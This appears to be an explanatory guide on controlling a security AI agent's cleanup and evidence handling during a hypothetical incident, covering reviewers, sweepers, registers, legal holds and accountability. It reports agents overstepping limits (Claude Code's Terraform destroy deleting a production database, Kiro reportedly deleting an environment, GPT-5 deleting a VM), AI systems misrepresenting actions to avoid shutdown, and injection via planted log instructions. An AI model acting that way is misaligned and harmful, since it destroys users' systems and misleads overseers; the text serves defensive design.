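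A second agent can review every request without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so blocking those too would have raised the total to just 89.6%. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and logs the agent reads, which protects it from instructions planted there.

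The reviewer did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 overreaching actions from actual sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

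A second agent reviewing the requests could make the same mistake at 03:20 and treat approval to isolate one server as approval to isolate the next. When an alert starts the work, the reviewing agent also has no user messages to compare with the first agent's commands, so the company would have to give it the written policy instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The reviewing agent can reasonably refuse a request before it reaches the analyst, but it shouldn't give an approval that the policy reserves for a person.

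## Removing what the agent created

By 03:30 the agent at the invented company has created six temporary resources, and somebody has to remove them. Removal is awkward to delegate because it requires the power to delete, which permission schemes restrict more tightly than almost anything else. The eight rules for the 03:00 alert don't let the agent delete anything.

### Who may delete

Under Podala Narasimha's admission rules, an agent must propose deleting an application in a code repository, where a person reviews the proposal. That suits applications, which companies rarely delete, but investigations create resources that should last only hours. If a company handles 40 cases a month and each leaves six resources, an analyst would have to approve 240 deletions a month, and would probably stop reading them closely after the first few dozen.

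A general right to delete would be much worse, since an attacker could then plant a line in a log that gets the agent to delete the shop's database. Leaving everything in place isn't safe either. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, can carry contamination from one session to another if different users share it. An analysis machine left over from an earlier case could likewise contaminate tonight's investigation with another intruder's files.

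The usual compromise is to let the agent delete only what it created for the current case. A separate program, called a sweeper, finds and removes any leftover resources once they expire.

To enforce the agent's limit, the gateway keeps a register of everything it creates for the agent. When the agent asks to delete a machine, the gateway looks for the machine's identifier in the register, and the platform checks that the machine's labels name this agent and this case. The agent can't change labels after creation, so it can't relabel the web server and then delete it.

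A rule that the agent may delete only what it created does not protect the disk snapshots and the memory image, because the agent created those too. An intruder could plant an instruction to delete them, and the rule would allow the agent to follow it. The agent should therefore be allowed to delete the machines, roles and monitoring sessions it created, but not copies that might be evidence.

The sweeper might run once an hour and delete resources whose leases have ended. It needs broader permission to delete than the agent, but it is a much simpler program. It uses only labels, dates and the register, so an intruder has far less opportunity to influence it than to influence a language model that reads logs.

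An intruder who can change labels could still put an expired lease on the customer database and get the sweeper to delete it. The sweeper should therefore remove only items that are also in the register, and report any other expired item to a person. It also needs a cap on deletions per run. An alarm should sound if the sweeper stops running, because staff could easily mistake a broken sweeper for one that has nothing to delete.

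### The procedure

```
FOR EACH resource the case needs
  1. Write the planned resource in the register:
       type, account, reason, and how to undo it
  2. Put the owner, case number and lease in the creation request
  3. Create the resource and add its identifier to the register

WHEN the work ends or the lease runs out
  4. Close the case, so that nobody can create anything more for it
  5. Check for items the company must keep as evidence; set them aside
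  6. For each remaining item, in dependency order:
       if the agent created it: delete it
       if the agent changed it: restore the earlier value,
                                unless someone has changed it since
       if this fails: retry, then note the reason and go on
  7. Revoke the credentials issued for the case
  8. From a separate account, list everything that still has
       the case number
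  9. Report leftovers and failures to a named person
```

The first step, writing the records before the machine is created, guards against crashes. Suppose the gateway crashes at 03:04, just after the platform has started the analysis machine. If the gateway hadn't yet written its records, the machine would be running with no entry in the register. With the records already written, the worst outcome is an entry for a machine that doesn't exist, which one lookup will reveal. The crash may still lose the machine's identifier, but the cleanup can find the machine by its case number.

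Recording why the agent created something helps if the investigation started from a mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the company learns that the address was listed as malicious by mistake, it can use those links to find every copy, block and rule that the agent made because of that entry.

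"Dependency order" means removing the things that use a resource before the resource itself. The agent deletes the analysis machine first, then the working disk attached to it. If the agent tried to delete the disk first, the platform would probably reject the request because the machine was still using the disk.

The company revokes credentials late in the process because the agent needs them to clean up. If it revoked everything as soon as the case closed, the agent would be locked out with its resources still running. The agent's 15-minute credentials will have expired by the time cleanup starts, so it has to request new ones that allow deletion only within this case. A separate account then does the listing in step 8, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent.

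Steps 1 and 6 come from an older idea in database design. In a database transaction, either every change takes effect or none does. That doesn't work well for long jobs spread across several systems, so in 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the "saga", which splits a job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* applies this to cloud software. The software records how to undo each step as it goes, and works back through the record if the job fails.

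Undo steps can fail too. Microsoft recommends making each one safe to repeat, so that deleting a machine that is already gone counts as success. The software should also save its progress so that it can resume after an interruption. If a step keeps failing, the software should alert a person and give the reason. The steps don't always have to run in exact reverse order, and a company may undo the most sensitive change first.

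Several projects have adapted sagas for AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) divides the problem into finding the operation that undoes each tool call and finding that operation's inputs. An ordinary agent that is only prompted to recover from a failure has to infer the operation and its inputs from the conversation and the tools' descriptions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that are more structured. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the undo steps when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse a group of them, depending on a measure of the problem's severity.

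A model that misunderstands an action could also write the wrong undo step for it. The hypothetical company permits only a few actions, so its engineers can write and test each undo step themselves before the agent runs.

Some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. Copying a disk probably belongs in the middle group, because the agent can delete the copy but cannot undo the exposure if someone has already read it. According to the paper, rollback is the part of its design that is furthest ahead of what production systems can currently do.

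### Putting a changed setting back

Deleting a machine the agent created returns the forensic account to how it was. Restoring a setting that existed before the case is harder, because the agent has to know the earlier value and other people may have changed the setting since.

The agent turned on detailed logging for the web server. To make this reversible, the register must record both the earlier level, "normal", and the level the agent set, "detailed". At cleanup, the software reads the current level. If it is still "detailed", the software restores "normal". Otherwise, somebody has changed it since, and the software leaves it alone and asks.

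Comparing a setting's current value with the value the agent gave it can miss a decision to keep that value. At 05:00 an engineer might find the detailed logging useful and decide to leave it on. The cleanup would still switch it off, because the value hasn't changed. Checking the setting's history would help only if the engineer had saved the setting again. Otherwise the engineer needs some way to mark the change as one to keep, such as removing it from the list of things to undo.

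Lists that others also edit cause a different problem. At 03:20 the agent added a firewall rule to block the suspicious address, and at 05:00 the analyst added two more rules for other addresses the malware was using. Restoring the firewall's rules as they were at 03:19 would also delete the analyst's rules and reopen the route to the intruder. Microsoft warns about this for cloud software in general, because restoring the original state can overwrite changes that other programs have made. The agent should remove only its own rule.

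The setting can also change between the agent's check and the restoration. Some platforms prevent the agent from overwriting that change by accepting an update only if the setting is still at the version the agent last read. On other platforms, the company can lock the setting for a few seconds.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it, and one agent then checks whether the repair worked. If the check fails or the device's health gets worse, the system restores the saved configuration without asking anyone. Malik reports that the system rolled back a small percentage of attempts and that every rollback finished in time.

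Malik works for Microsoft's cloud networking group, and the paper doesn't report how many changes the system rolled back. The setting also differs from an investigation, because a repair agent checks its change soon afterwards and can lock the device while it works. The 03:00 agent may not restore the firewall until three days later, after several people have worked on it.

### Credentials, clusters and penetration tests

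Credentials that expire are the easiest to clean up, since a password that stops working after 15 minutes doesn't need to be deleted. Machines and snapshots usually don't expire. The cloud provider keeps the machines running and the snapshots stored, and charges for both, until someone removes them. Labeling them with an expiry time has no effect unless a program checks the label and removes them.

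Owner references and foreground deletion in Kubernetes can help remove what an agent created. An owner reference marks one object, the dependent, as belonging to another, the owner. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that deleting an owner normally deletes its dependents too. By default, Kubernetes deletes the owner first, then the dependents in the background. In foreground deletion, the owner stays visible, marked for deletion, until Kubernetes has deleted the dependents it has identified that are set to block the owner's deletion.

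A company could copy this idea by creating an object for each case and making it the owner of everything else the agent creates for that case. When the analyst closes the case, the case object and everything it owns are deleted. A label with the case number could also group these objects, but an owner reference also establishes what controls each object, which helps parts of the system avoid interfering with each other's objects.

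The other feature, a finalizer, is a marker that stops the system from deleting an object until another task is finished. In the Kubernetes documentation's example, an administrator deletes a storage volume while an application is using it, and the volume stays in a "Terminating" state until the application stops using it. A security team could use a finalizer to keep a snapshot until someone has checked whether it is evidence. But if the program that should remove the marker fails, the object can stay "Terminating" indefinitely, so the sweeper should report any object that has been in that state for more than a day.

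Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and an owner reference can't link an object to an owner in a different namespace. If an engineer creates such a link anyway, Kubernetes treats the owner as missing and may delete the dependent object. The 03:00 case has a similar split, with one snapshot in the server's account and another in the forensic account. The company has to clean up each account separately, and if an item's owner is missing, someone should ask why before deleting the item.

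Two cleanup processes can also interfere with each other. Kubernetes checks for unused containers (packaged programs) every minute and removes them, and its documentation advises against outside cleanup tools because these can remove containers that should exist. Similarly, the sweeper could delete the analysis machine while the agent is still saving its results. A short grace period after each lease ends would prevent most such accidents.

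Security teams have a closer precedent in penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. The testers, like a security agent, have unusual access for a short time, and they leave accounts and tools behind. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* gives them several duties:

- Each tester who needs administrator rights gets a new account, and the company disables or deletes it at the end.
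- Testers remove any tools they installed on the company's systems, together with the files those tools produced.
- The plan for the test states how the team will remove data afterwards.
- The testers keep a log of each command, with the time, the tester's name, the tool and the machines involved, so that the company can distinguish their actions from a real attacker's.

The guide also says that some organisations don't let outside testers access the data after the final report, so a qualified employee of the tested organisation has to verify that it is gone. NIST says an organisation can ask staff to sign a statement that they have fixed the weaknesses a test reveals. This is cheaper than a technical check but riskier. An agent's report that it has cleaned up is similar to such a statement.

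NIST also says that simple deletion isn't enough for sensitive data, because recovery tools may bring a deleted file back. Overwriting is one acceptable remedy. A cloud customer usually can't overwrite the provider's physical disks, but can encrypt the copies with a key made for the case and destroy the key afterwards. That would make the forensic snapshot and any other copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including copies the agent forgot. This method doesn't suit the first snapshot, which uses the web server's own key, because the company still needs that key.

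### The six resources on a 72-hour lease

The alert arrived at 03:00 on a Tuesday, and the head of security allows up to 72 hours, so nothing the agent created should remain after 03:00 on Friday unless a person renews it. Most of the six items should be gone sooner.

| Resource | When to remove it | How | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary role on the server | When the memory copy finishes | Put the website's usual role back | An intruder may have copied its credentials |
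| Disk snapshot in the server's account | When someone has verified the forensic copy | Delete it | Deleting it too early could lose the disk's 03:00 state |
| Analysis machine | 07:00, its original limit | Delete the machine, then its working disk | The working disk is a full copy of the server's disk |
| Traffic-copying session | When the analyst no longer needs it, or at 72 hours | Stop the session, then delete the captured traffic | Stopping the session doesn't delete what it captured |
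| Disk snapshot in the forensic account | 72 hours, unless it is evidence | Delete it | Someone may have made further copies |
| Memory image | 72 hours, unless it is evidence | Delete every stored version | The passwords in it work until the company changes them |

The agent should remove the temporary role within minutes, because the intruder may be able to use it. Every other item can wait until step 7. The agent also has to restore the website's usual role, which the temporary one replaced. But if the analyst has since isolated the server with a role that denies everything, restoring the usual role would undo part of the containment. The agent can avoid this by checking, as in step 6, whether the current role is still the one it attached.

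The memory image may survive an ordinary deletion because some file stores keep previous versions of every file to protect against accidents. Anyone who can read those versions can still get the passwords in the image.

On Friday at 03:00 a program in a separate account searches both accounts for the case number. It should find only what someone has renewed or kept as evidence. Copies don't always inherit the original's labels, so the program should also look for snapshots and disks with no labels. It reports anything it finds to the analyst, along with the name of the person responsible for removing it. Each item stays on a list until the next search confirms that it is gone.

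A 72-hour lease may include only one working day. If the alert had come at 03:00 on a Saturday, the lease would have ended at 03:00 on Tuesday. The company could count working days instead, or warn the analyst a day before the lease ends. Only a person should be able to renew the lease, and they should have to give a reason and a new end date.

### How many would be left over

An orphaned resource is one that still exists after its investigation has ended and that nobody is managing. With invented figures, a company can estimate how many to expect. Suppose it handles 40 cases a month, each case creates six resources, and 2% of removals fail:

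40 × 6 × 0.02 = 4.8 orphans a month, or about 58 a year

If a sweeper then misses 1% of those, about 0.6 a year remain, which is one every 20 months or so.

Three of the six resources are copies of a disk or memory, so without a sweeper about 29 of the year's 58 orphans would contain customer records or passwords. If staff looked for leftovers only once a year, an average of 29 orphans of all kinds would exist at any time. An hourly sweeper reduces both how many orphans there are and how long they last.

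The estimate of 0.6 orphans a year holds only if the sweeper's failures are independent of the agent's. Both may fail for the same reason, for example because an engineer forgot to give them access to one region of the cloud, or because a label they both rely on is missing. Suppose a quarter of the agent's failed removals have a cause that also stops the sweeper from removing the resource. Those 14.4 orphans a year all remain, together with 1% of the other 43.2, for a total of about 15. That is roughly 25 times the first estimate, although neither program has become less reliable on its own.

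The calculation also covers only resources that somebody knew about, and the earlier list of six omitted the analysis machine's working disk. If the agent forgot that disk every time, it would leave 40 orphans a month, or 480 a year, far more than the failed removals produce. A sweeper that could recognise the disks would miss about five a year, but one that relied on the same incomplete list would miss all 480. The company would probably gain more from enforcing labels at creation than from making deletion more reliable.

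There seem to be no published measurements of how many cloud resources security agents leave behind, so nobody can say whether 2% is high or low. *Always-On Agents* coded 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. None of them scored how well an agent reverses its tools' outside effects after its authority has lapsed, which is nearly what a company needs to know about cleanup.

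Two studies of other agents report related problems. *ThunderAgent* (2026), which presents a system for running many agents efficiently, reports that disk use in current systems grows steadily with the number of jobs completed, because nobody reclaims the software images those jobs used. Eventually the disk fills up and the system becomes unstable. Jianshu She's *AgentRM* (2026), which draws partly on more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks, tested a program that manages agents' resources. The baseline left 29 stuck "zombie" agents, and the new program left none. These results suggest that agents leave things behind unless other software cleans up after them, but they cover only images and stuck agents, so they don't give a failure rate for deleting snapshots or roles.

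A company can measure its own failure rate with the list from step 8, but this takes time. At 240 removals a month, a month with no failures is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

### When cleanup deletes the wrong thing

A mistaken deletion can shut down a business in minutes, while an orphaned resource causes problems more slowly. The best-documented case of mistaken deletion involves a coding agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes how Claude Code deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, on 26 February 2026.

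Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. He used Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from a written description and records what it manages in a "state file". To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything again.

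Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. He then asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and Claude began by identifying them with AWS's own tools. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then suggested using Terraform's "destroy" command instead, which it said would be cleaner because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let Claude run the command.

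The command deleted the database, its automatic backups, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account, in which a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat production systems as safe to delete.

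Claude's reasoning was close to the rule that an agent may delete what it created. The rule failed because the list it relied on had changed, and Claude was able to change that list. A register that only the gateway can write to would have blocked that change. Checking each item's labels would also have helped, because the course database was unrelated to that evening's work. One command deleted everything at once, so neither Grigorev nor any other control could stop the deletion after the first wrong item.

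Grigorev blames himself for the incident. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, has turned on deletion protection, and stores the state file in one shared place. He also reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Every night, another program restores the latest backup to a new database, checks that it works, and deletes the previous night's copy. This tests the backups well, but the program now deletes a copy of the production database every day, so it needs the same care in selecting which copy to delete.

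In the second, less clear case, the Financial Times reported, according to GeekWire, that AWS engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second incident at AWS. It does not say in the rebuttal whether Kiro deleted an environment.

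The two versions are compatible on the main point, because the agent may have made a bad decision that a role with excessive permissions let it carry out. The distinction between AI error and user error matters little to a company designing its own controls, since it can limit the role's permissions but can't rely on the agent to choose well.

Neither Claude Code nor Kiro was working as a security agent, and Kiro apparently wasn't removing leftovers from an earlier job. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports a smaller example from office work. Agents in the test had access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. These cases show that agents can delete the wrong thing, but not how often it happens.

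After these incidents, Amazon required a second person to review access to production systems, and Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. A company with 240 deletions a month can't easily have a person review every one, but it can reserve review for requests that don't look like a normal cleanup. The 03:00 case should involve at most seven deletions, counting the working disk, so the gateway could block an eighth and call the analyst. It should also refuse any command that deletes a whole group of resources at once, and require the agent to name each item.

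## Evidence that must be kept and who answers for it

A cleanup that removes dangerous leftovers can also remove the proof of what an intruder did, or of what the agent did. Customers notice within minutes when an agent deletes a live database, but a missing log may go unnoticed until an investigator, a regulator or a court asks for it months later.

### The agent that cleaned up the firewall logs

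In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, a malicious insider hid the deletion of firewall logs in a routine request. The insider asked the updating agent to install a patch and added, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". Those logs list the connections that the firewall allowed or refused, so they may have been the best record of what the insider had been doing.

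Deleting the firewall logs differs from the agent's deletion of its analysis machine at 07:00 in the invented company's forensic account, though the two look similar. The machine exists only because of the case, its results are safe elsewhere, and a rule set its removal time before anyone knew what the investigation would find. The firewall logs existed before the insider's request and recorded events unrelated to the patch. The agent could have installed the patch without touching them, and the insider had no authority over them.

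A company can properly delete firewall logs after 90 days to save storage and limit the personal data it holds. That routine becomes a problem if it continues after the company has reason to expect a lawsuit about something in the logs. In US federal courts, a party that can anticipate litigation must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic information. If it doesn't, and the lost information can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side, even if somebody merely forgot to pause the deletion. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the information was unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

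The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents be unable to write to logs. With that restriction, the agent could not have carried out the insider's request, however it interpreted the words. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. Review is a weaker control because people approve things out of habit, but it helps with agents that manage storage and therefore have to handle log files.

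### What to remove and what to keep

The company can sort everything an investigation produces by who may delete it.

| Treatment | Examples from the 03:00 case | Who may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove when the work ends | Analysis machine, working disk, temporary role, credentials, temporary firewall rules | The agent or the sweeper |
| Keep for a set time | Disk and memory images, captured traffic, case notes | The sweeper, if nobody needs the item as evidence |
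| Never let the agent alter | Audit logs, the gateway's register, approvals, the cleanup record | A storage system that the agent can't reach, when the retention period ends |

One resource can belong in two rows. The agent can stop the traffic-copying session, but the traffic already captured may be evidence. It can also remove its block on an address, but the record of when the block applied has to stay.

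An audit log records who did what and when, including every command the agent sends. The company doesn't have to keep it forever. The agencies point out that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of background text make agents' logs very large and repetitive. The company might keep commands, results and approvals for a year but the model's working text for only three months. The working text also repeats whatever the agent read, including customer records, which is another reason to delete it sooner.

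### Proving that nobody changed a copy

The kind of hash that ties an approval to one command can also show whether a file has changed. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single byte of a disk image produces a completely different code. In its 2006 forensic guide, NIST advises investigators to compute hashes of the original and the copy and check that they match.

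That advice needs adapting for a cloud server that is still running, because its disk changes every second. The company can instead compare the hashes of its two snapshots and, once they match, delete the one in the server's account. Memory is harder to verify because nobody can take the same image twice. The collection program should compute the hash as soon as it finishes, but the hash can show only that the image hasn't changed since then.

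A matching hash also doesn't prove the original data was accurate, because the intruder may have edited the server's logs before 03:00. Anyone who can replace both an image and its hash can hide a change, so the hash belongs in a separate account.

Hashes can protect a log as well. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

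The SENTINEL-RL design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues has a signed ledger that software can add to but not edit. For each decision, it records the time, the policy version, the system's confidence, the evidence cited and a hash of the network's state. A separate log names the analyst who approved each action. The researchers report that risk officers repeatedly called the ledger the system's most critical asset, but they don't report any attempt to tamper with it. The hash can confirm that a saved copy of the network's state is the right one, but it can't recreate that state, so somebody has to save the copy too.

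Write-once storage prevents changes to a file until a set date, rather than revealing them afterwards. In the strictest versions, even the company's administrators can't delete the file early or shorten the lock, though they can extend it. A company should therefore start with a short lock and extend it when necessary. Otherwise, if someone mistakenly locks a disk image full of customer records for seven years, the company can't delete it before then. The agent's storage limits also matter, because an attacker who got it to fill the locked store with junk would leave the company paying to store the junk until the lock expired.

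### Who held the evidence

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, with proof that nobody altered it. NIST's 2006 guide describes a log of every person who had the evidence, what they did with it and when. Investigators store the original securely, work only on a copy and verify both. If possible, one person at the scene acts as evidence custodian and labels every item.

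Holding evidence in a cloud means being able to open it, so the forensics account's access log records most of what a custody form would. Kauffman and Jakubowski recommend using AWS's logging tools to track changes in that account and monitor who opens the stored copies. When an agent opens a copy, the log entry should name the agent and the person who owns its permission.

NIST also wants investigators to record every step and every tool in enough detail that another analyst could repeat the process. An agent may act differently on a second run, so the record has to contain the exact commands, not just the request that led to them. NIST advises keeping old versions of forensic procedures too, in case a court needs to know which one applied. For an agent, the equivalent is keeping the system prompt, the policy and the name of the model version. The vendor may have withdrawn that model by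 the time a case reaches court, so the company can't count on rerunning it.

Kauffman and Jakubowski don't intend their AWS framework to produce evidence for a court, though a judge might still admit what it collects. A company that expects a prosecution shouldn't rely on the framework alone. It should ask its lawyers beforehand what the courts in its country require and which material the police should collect themselves.

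In NIST's current incident-response guide, Nelson and colleagues accept that organisations might not follow formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware infections don't lead to prosecution. They still count the collected data as evidence. How long to keep it depends partly on the chance of prosecution and on the cost of storing both the data and the equipment needed to read it later.

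Under the 2006 guide, analysts or managers should decide before collection whether the evidence may be needed for legal or disciplinary proceedings. At 03:00 those people are asleep, but software can record the chain of custody with almost no extra work. The company can therefore record it in every case and wait until morning to decide how long to keep the copies. If it is unclear whether to preserve something, NIST's general rule is to preserve it.

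### Legal holds and the duty to delete

A legal hold is an instruction to keep material because of a dispute, an investigation or a legal duty, and it overrides the normal deletion dates. The invented company's lawyer issues holds by adding them to a list that the sweeper checks before every deletion. If the sweeper can't read the list, it deletes nothing that might be evidence and alerts a person. The agent may suggest a hold but can't lift one, because otherwise an intruder could plant an instruction telling the agent to lift it.

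By 03:20 on Tuesday the agent has found a program reading the customer database, so the alert is no longer in doubt. Under the GDPR, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also document what happened. If the company counts as aware from 03:20, the notification is due by 03:20 on Friday. The 72-hour lease on the disk image ends at 03:00 that day, so the sweeper would delete the main evidence 20 minutes before the deadline.

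But the GDPR's duty to delete data once its purpose ends also covers the customer records in the disk image. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping such an image. A company can refuse a customer's deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim, but not merely because the data might be useful one day. A US court order or lawsuit isn't enough by itself to justify keeping the data either, because only EU or member state law counts as a legal obligation that justifies processing under the GDPR. The company would need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself.

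One compromise is to keep only the malicious program, the relevant log entries and the list of affected customers, and delete the full image. This greatly reduces the personal data kept, but if the case goes to court, the other side can't check what the analyst left out. When a dispute looks likely, the company can instead encrypt the full image and give the key to the lawyer, so that analysts need permission to open it again.

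Someone has to decide whether the copies must be kept, and at the invented company that is the lawyer. The lawyer first asks the head of security what the copies contain and the data protection officer whether keeping them is proportionate. The lawyer then writes down the reason for the decision and a date for reviewing it. In this case, the lawyer puts the disk and memory images on hold on Tuesday morning and will review the hold after 90 days.

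### The cleanup record

The cleanup record lets someone who wasn't there check what the agent created and what happened to it. It first describes the case as a whole.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Night security agent, with the versions of its model, system prompt and policy |
| What started the work | The monitoring system's alert, Tuesday 03:00 |
| Authorising rule | The policy for servers contacting malicious addresses, which the head of security owns |
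| Authorising person | The analyst on call, who approved isolating the server at 03:25 |
| Closed by | The incident lead, Friday 11:00 |

Below this comes one row for everything the agent created or changed. Times are on Tuesday unless the row gives another day.

| Item | Created | Removal time or reason for keeping it | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary role | 03:02 | Removed 03:11 | Gone at 04:00 |
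| Analysis machine | 03:04 | Removed 07:00 | Gone at 08:00 |
| Memory image | 03:10 | Kept under legal hold, review in 90 days | Present, hash matches |
| Snapshot in the server's account | 03:11 | Removed 09:40, after comparison with the other snapshot | Gone at 10:00 |
| Extra logging | 03:12 | Returned to normal Wednesday 17:00 | Setting read at 18:00 |
| Traffic-copying session | 03:13 | Stopped 03:40, captured traffic kept under the same hold | No session at 04:00 |
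| Snapshot in the forensic account | 03:18 | Kept under legal hold, review in 90 days | Present, hash matches |
| Working disk | 03:19 | Removed 07:01 | Gone at 08:00 |
| Block on the address | 03:20 | Kept, because the analyst made it permanent | Rule present Friday |
| Isolation of the server | 03:26 | Ended Thursday, when staff replaced the server | New server checked Thursday |

The agent writes only its reasons for each action in this record. The gateway fills in the creation and removal times, and a program in a separate account fills in the last column. The incident lead can't close the case until every row has a confirmation. Few people should be able to read the finished record, because it may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed or name an employee under suspicion. Nelson and colleagues note that the incident lead is often responsible for protecting such records.

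The record needs independent confirmation because the agent may know only that the platform accepted its request to delete the analysis machine, and the deletion can still fail. If the agent looks for the machine in the wrong region, or with an account that lacks access to it, it will find nothing and conclude that the deletion worked. The intruder could also mislead it by planting a false message that someone has already removed the machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

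The logs can show that the agent sent a deletion request at 07:00 and that the platform completed it. Someone could have restored the machine at 07:30, so a listing from the separate account at 08:00 shows whether it exists at that time. Neither record shows whether anyone copied the working disk before the deletion, so the incident lead should also check the access log.

Many organisations couldn't produce such a record. In the survey of IT and security decision-makers that Help Net Security described, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The gap is likely to be worst where several agents share a task. The Five Eyes agencies describe a group of agents that makes a mistake while approving payments. Each agent handled only part of the work and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell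 which decision caused the error. A case number in every agent's log would at least let an investigator put the steps in order.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the isolation at 03:25 had cut off a healthy payment server, because the company's inventory had two servers' names the wrong way round. Several parties might have to answer for it:

- The head of security owns the standing permission, and answers for its scope, its expiry date and whether anyone reviewed it.
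- The analyst answers for approving the isolation, judged by what the screen showed at the time. An analyst who checked the name against a wrong inventory made a reasonable decision.
- The security chief answers for the gateway, the logs and the means of stopping the agent. At this company that is the head of security again.
- The company answers to its customers, its regulators and the courts.
- The vendor answers to the company for whatever the contract promises.

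Naming an owner inside the company settles who must explain the mistake and fix its cause, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes its customers. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have consistently held that deploying an agent doesn't transfer accountability. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. That was a small claim about wrong advice, though, and an agent that shuts down a supplier's server could raise harder questions.

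A company may be able to claim against a vendor under its contract, so Nandakumara's further statement that "the vendor is never the answer" goes too far. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, EU product liability rules also treat software as a product, so a vendor may owe compensation to people who are injured or lose private data because of defective software. Those rules don't cover a company's own lost sales. Recovering those depends on the contract, which may offer little protection.

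### Binding duties and advice

The Five Eyes guidance recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for an agent's errors. An organisation that ignores this advice breaks no law by doing so, but a court might later consider the guidance when deciding whether the organisation took reasonable care.

Financial firms in the UK have a binding duty that covers AI, though it doesn't mention AI by name. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It is less clear what counts as reasonable for an AI agent. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for practical guidance on this by the end of the year, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).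 The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the regulators, responded in October with examples of good and poor practice.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) creates no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the FCA's examples are illustrative and cover AI from outside suppliers as well as a firm's own. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, interprets the FCA's message to mean that firms can't outsource responsibility to a vendor or a model.

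Some of the FCA's findings apply directly to security agents. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear way to raise risks as they emerged or to challenge decisions. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting, and plans a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the FCA's examples of good and poor practice do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

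In Australia, the line between duty and advice is less clear. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, set out its expectations of them in an April letter. These include clear ownership of each AI system from design to decommissioning, an inventory of AI tools and human involvement in high-risk decisions. APRA had found that decommissioning was one of the weak points at large firms. When it published the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage.

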